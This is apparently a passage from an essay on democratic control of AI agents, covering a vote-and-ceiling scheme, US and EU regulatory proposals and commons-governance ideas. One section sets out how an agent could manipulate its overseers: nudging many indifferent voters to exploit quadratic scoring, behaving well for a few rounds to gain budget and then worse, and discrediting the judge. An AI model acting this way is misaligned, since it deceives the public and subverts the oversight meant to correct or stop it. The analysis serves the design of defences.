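The design adapts provision-point mechanisms, which were meant for projects such as bridges and parks. People pledge money, and the project goes ahead if the pledges reach a target. Unlike a bridge, an AI agent might persuade people to pay for it, which Chandra and colleagues call the central unsolved problem.

The list θ records what the agent is truly worth to each person, with losses as negative numbers, and θ̃ is the same list after the agent has influenced people. In the paper, the system is robust up to a level δ if no manipulation with ‖θ̃ − θ‖ ≤ δ changes the decision. The paper contains no proof that its design is robust at any level.

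Judging by the city's numbers, it may not be very robust. In week 3 each side scores 100 and the agent stops. Suppose the agent then convinces one supporter that it is worth 9 credits to him instead of 4. The supporters' score rises to 121, well short of the 150 they need to restart it. Now suppose the agent instead gains the same 5 credits by convincing five people who didn't care either way that it is worth 1 credit to each of them. The score rises to 225 and the agent starts again. The square roots that protect poor residents from a rich one also make it easy to win by persuading many people very slightly.

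Language models are already good at persuading people and at getting sympathisers to act, and an agent would need both skills to get five mild supporters to vote. An agent could also influence residents without talking to them, because they judge it partly by its record. It could behave well for several rounds to win a larger budget, then behave worse.

The paper offers three partial defences against manipulation. The bond and the forecasts depend on what the judge finds rather than what people think. The people who run the agent are separate from those who govern it. A vote to stop the agent leads to a review, which gives people time to notice manipulation. But the decision to run the agent depends entirely on the credits people spend. The judge's findings affect that decision only if voters hear about them and believe them. An agent that already had voters' trust might well persuade them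 that the judge was wrong.

A simpler precaution is to choose agents that don't need to talk to voters. A grid agent can move electricity without writing to anyone. A content moderation agent is much riskier because it can influence what people read about it. Chandra and colleagues don't include this criterion among their five features, but it would be worth adding. A council could also forbid the agent from writing about itself and have a person prepare the information for each vote.

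### Who could set the ceiling

The ceiling is what protects people when the council votes badly, but the paper takes it as given. American fishery councils can rely on scientists who can estimate how much fishing a stock can sustain. Nobody has an equally well-tested way to estimate how many tool calls a grid agent can safely make in a week.

The European Union already has some of the powers that an outside body would need. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). These powers apply to the company that supplies a model. The Commission could use them to keep a dangerous model away from the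 city, but not to decide how much the city should let an approved model do.

In the United States, Congress has three serious bills to consider, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in who does the testing and how strict the rules are:

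| Bill | Who tests the models | Main feature |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards before companies use or release them |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Companies need approval before they release an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

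The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the paper calls a ceiling. It would let CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards, set binding limits on how fast companies' models gain capabilities or on what goes into developing them. A company couldn't exceed these limits however popular its model was. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would give the paper's offer of limited liability some value. The sponsors released an outline in November 2026 that includes civil penalties and emergency powers (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). They were still asking experts for comments on the text.

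Hashim and colleagues think the bill's biggest problem is delay. The Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. A company might replace its models several times before then.

Other proposals cover smaller parts of the problem. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). A council that wanted to reduce an agent's budget would need something like this, along with the right to have it used. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, but a framework that a company writes for itself is not an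 outside limit. A coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Public Citizen made this objection in a September 2026 letter to the Senate, and asked for government standards and mandatory, independent audits (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

All of these proposals cover powerful models and their developers. An electricity regulator could better decide what an agent may do to a city's grid, because it knows which homes must never lose power. The most workable arrangement might therefore have a national body that decides which models are safe to use, a specialist regulator that limits what each kind of agent may do with them, and a council that decides whether and how much a particular agent runs. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so a state could add the specialist regulator and the council without waiting for Congress.

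Who chooses the testers would also matter. A deployer that could pick and pay its own verification organisation would have even more influence over its ceiling than fishery councils have over theirs by appointing their scientists.

### Other proposals for shared control

Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, are wary of both chips and councils. They regard algorithms as institutions because algorithms, like laws, shape what people can do. An AI agent is unusual because it can both help set the rules and act under them. They complain that the usual response to a fast agent is to add another automated system to watch it, which leaves people with less and less to decide. They want people to define and record each agent's goals and to keep control of audits.

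Almeida and colleagues prefer local experiments, in which the people concerned take part directly, over large multi-stakeholder councils. Their example is GovAI, an Australian government platform on which public servants develop and test AI tools. This is a good way to find out what works before an agent affects many people. But public servants mostly speak for the agency that will use the tool, and Almeida and colleagues don't explain how a member of the public could stop it. They would probably find the paper's licence too automated, although people decide whether to issue it and the chip only carries out their decision.

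In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) classifies existing arrangements, such as data cooperatives and public computing centres. His taxonomy crosses five shared resources (data, computing, models, knowledge and energy) with Ostrom's eight principles, which gives 40 combinations. He rates how well developed each one is and describes the result as a map rather than a measurement. He argues that groups that share only one resource tend to be fragile because someone else still controls the others. For example, if members of a cooperative own the data but rent the computing, the owner of the computers can still set terms.

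Most of this concerns what goes into AI systems, and a deployed agent raises different problems. A tenant wants the plumber to come and may not care about owning a share of the model. Garrido-Merchán's finding on sanctions is still useful. Graduated sanctions are among the least developed features of these groups, and many of them can punish a member only by expelling it. Cutting the agent's computing budget provides a sanction short of expulsion. In the city's example, one extra objector cut the agent from 5,000 calls to 3,600, and another stopped it. The deployer bore the loss each time.

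Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies Ostrom's principles inside companies instead, as rules that keep employees and AI agents working towards the company's goals. This resembles the internal version of the licence that Chandra and colleagues suggest for laboratories. Such rules could help a retailer stop its refund agent from doing things the retailer doesn't want, but they would do little for a customer whose refund the retailer is willing to refuse.
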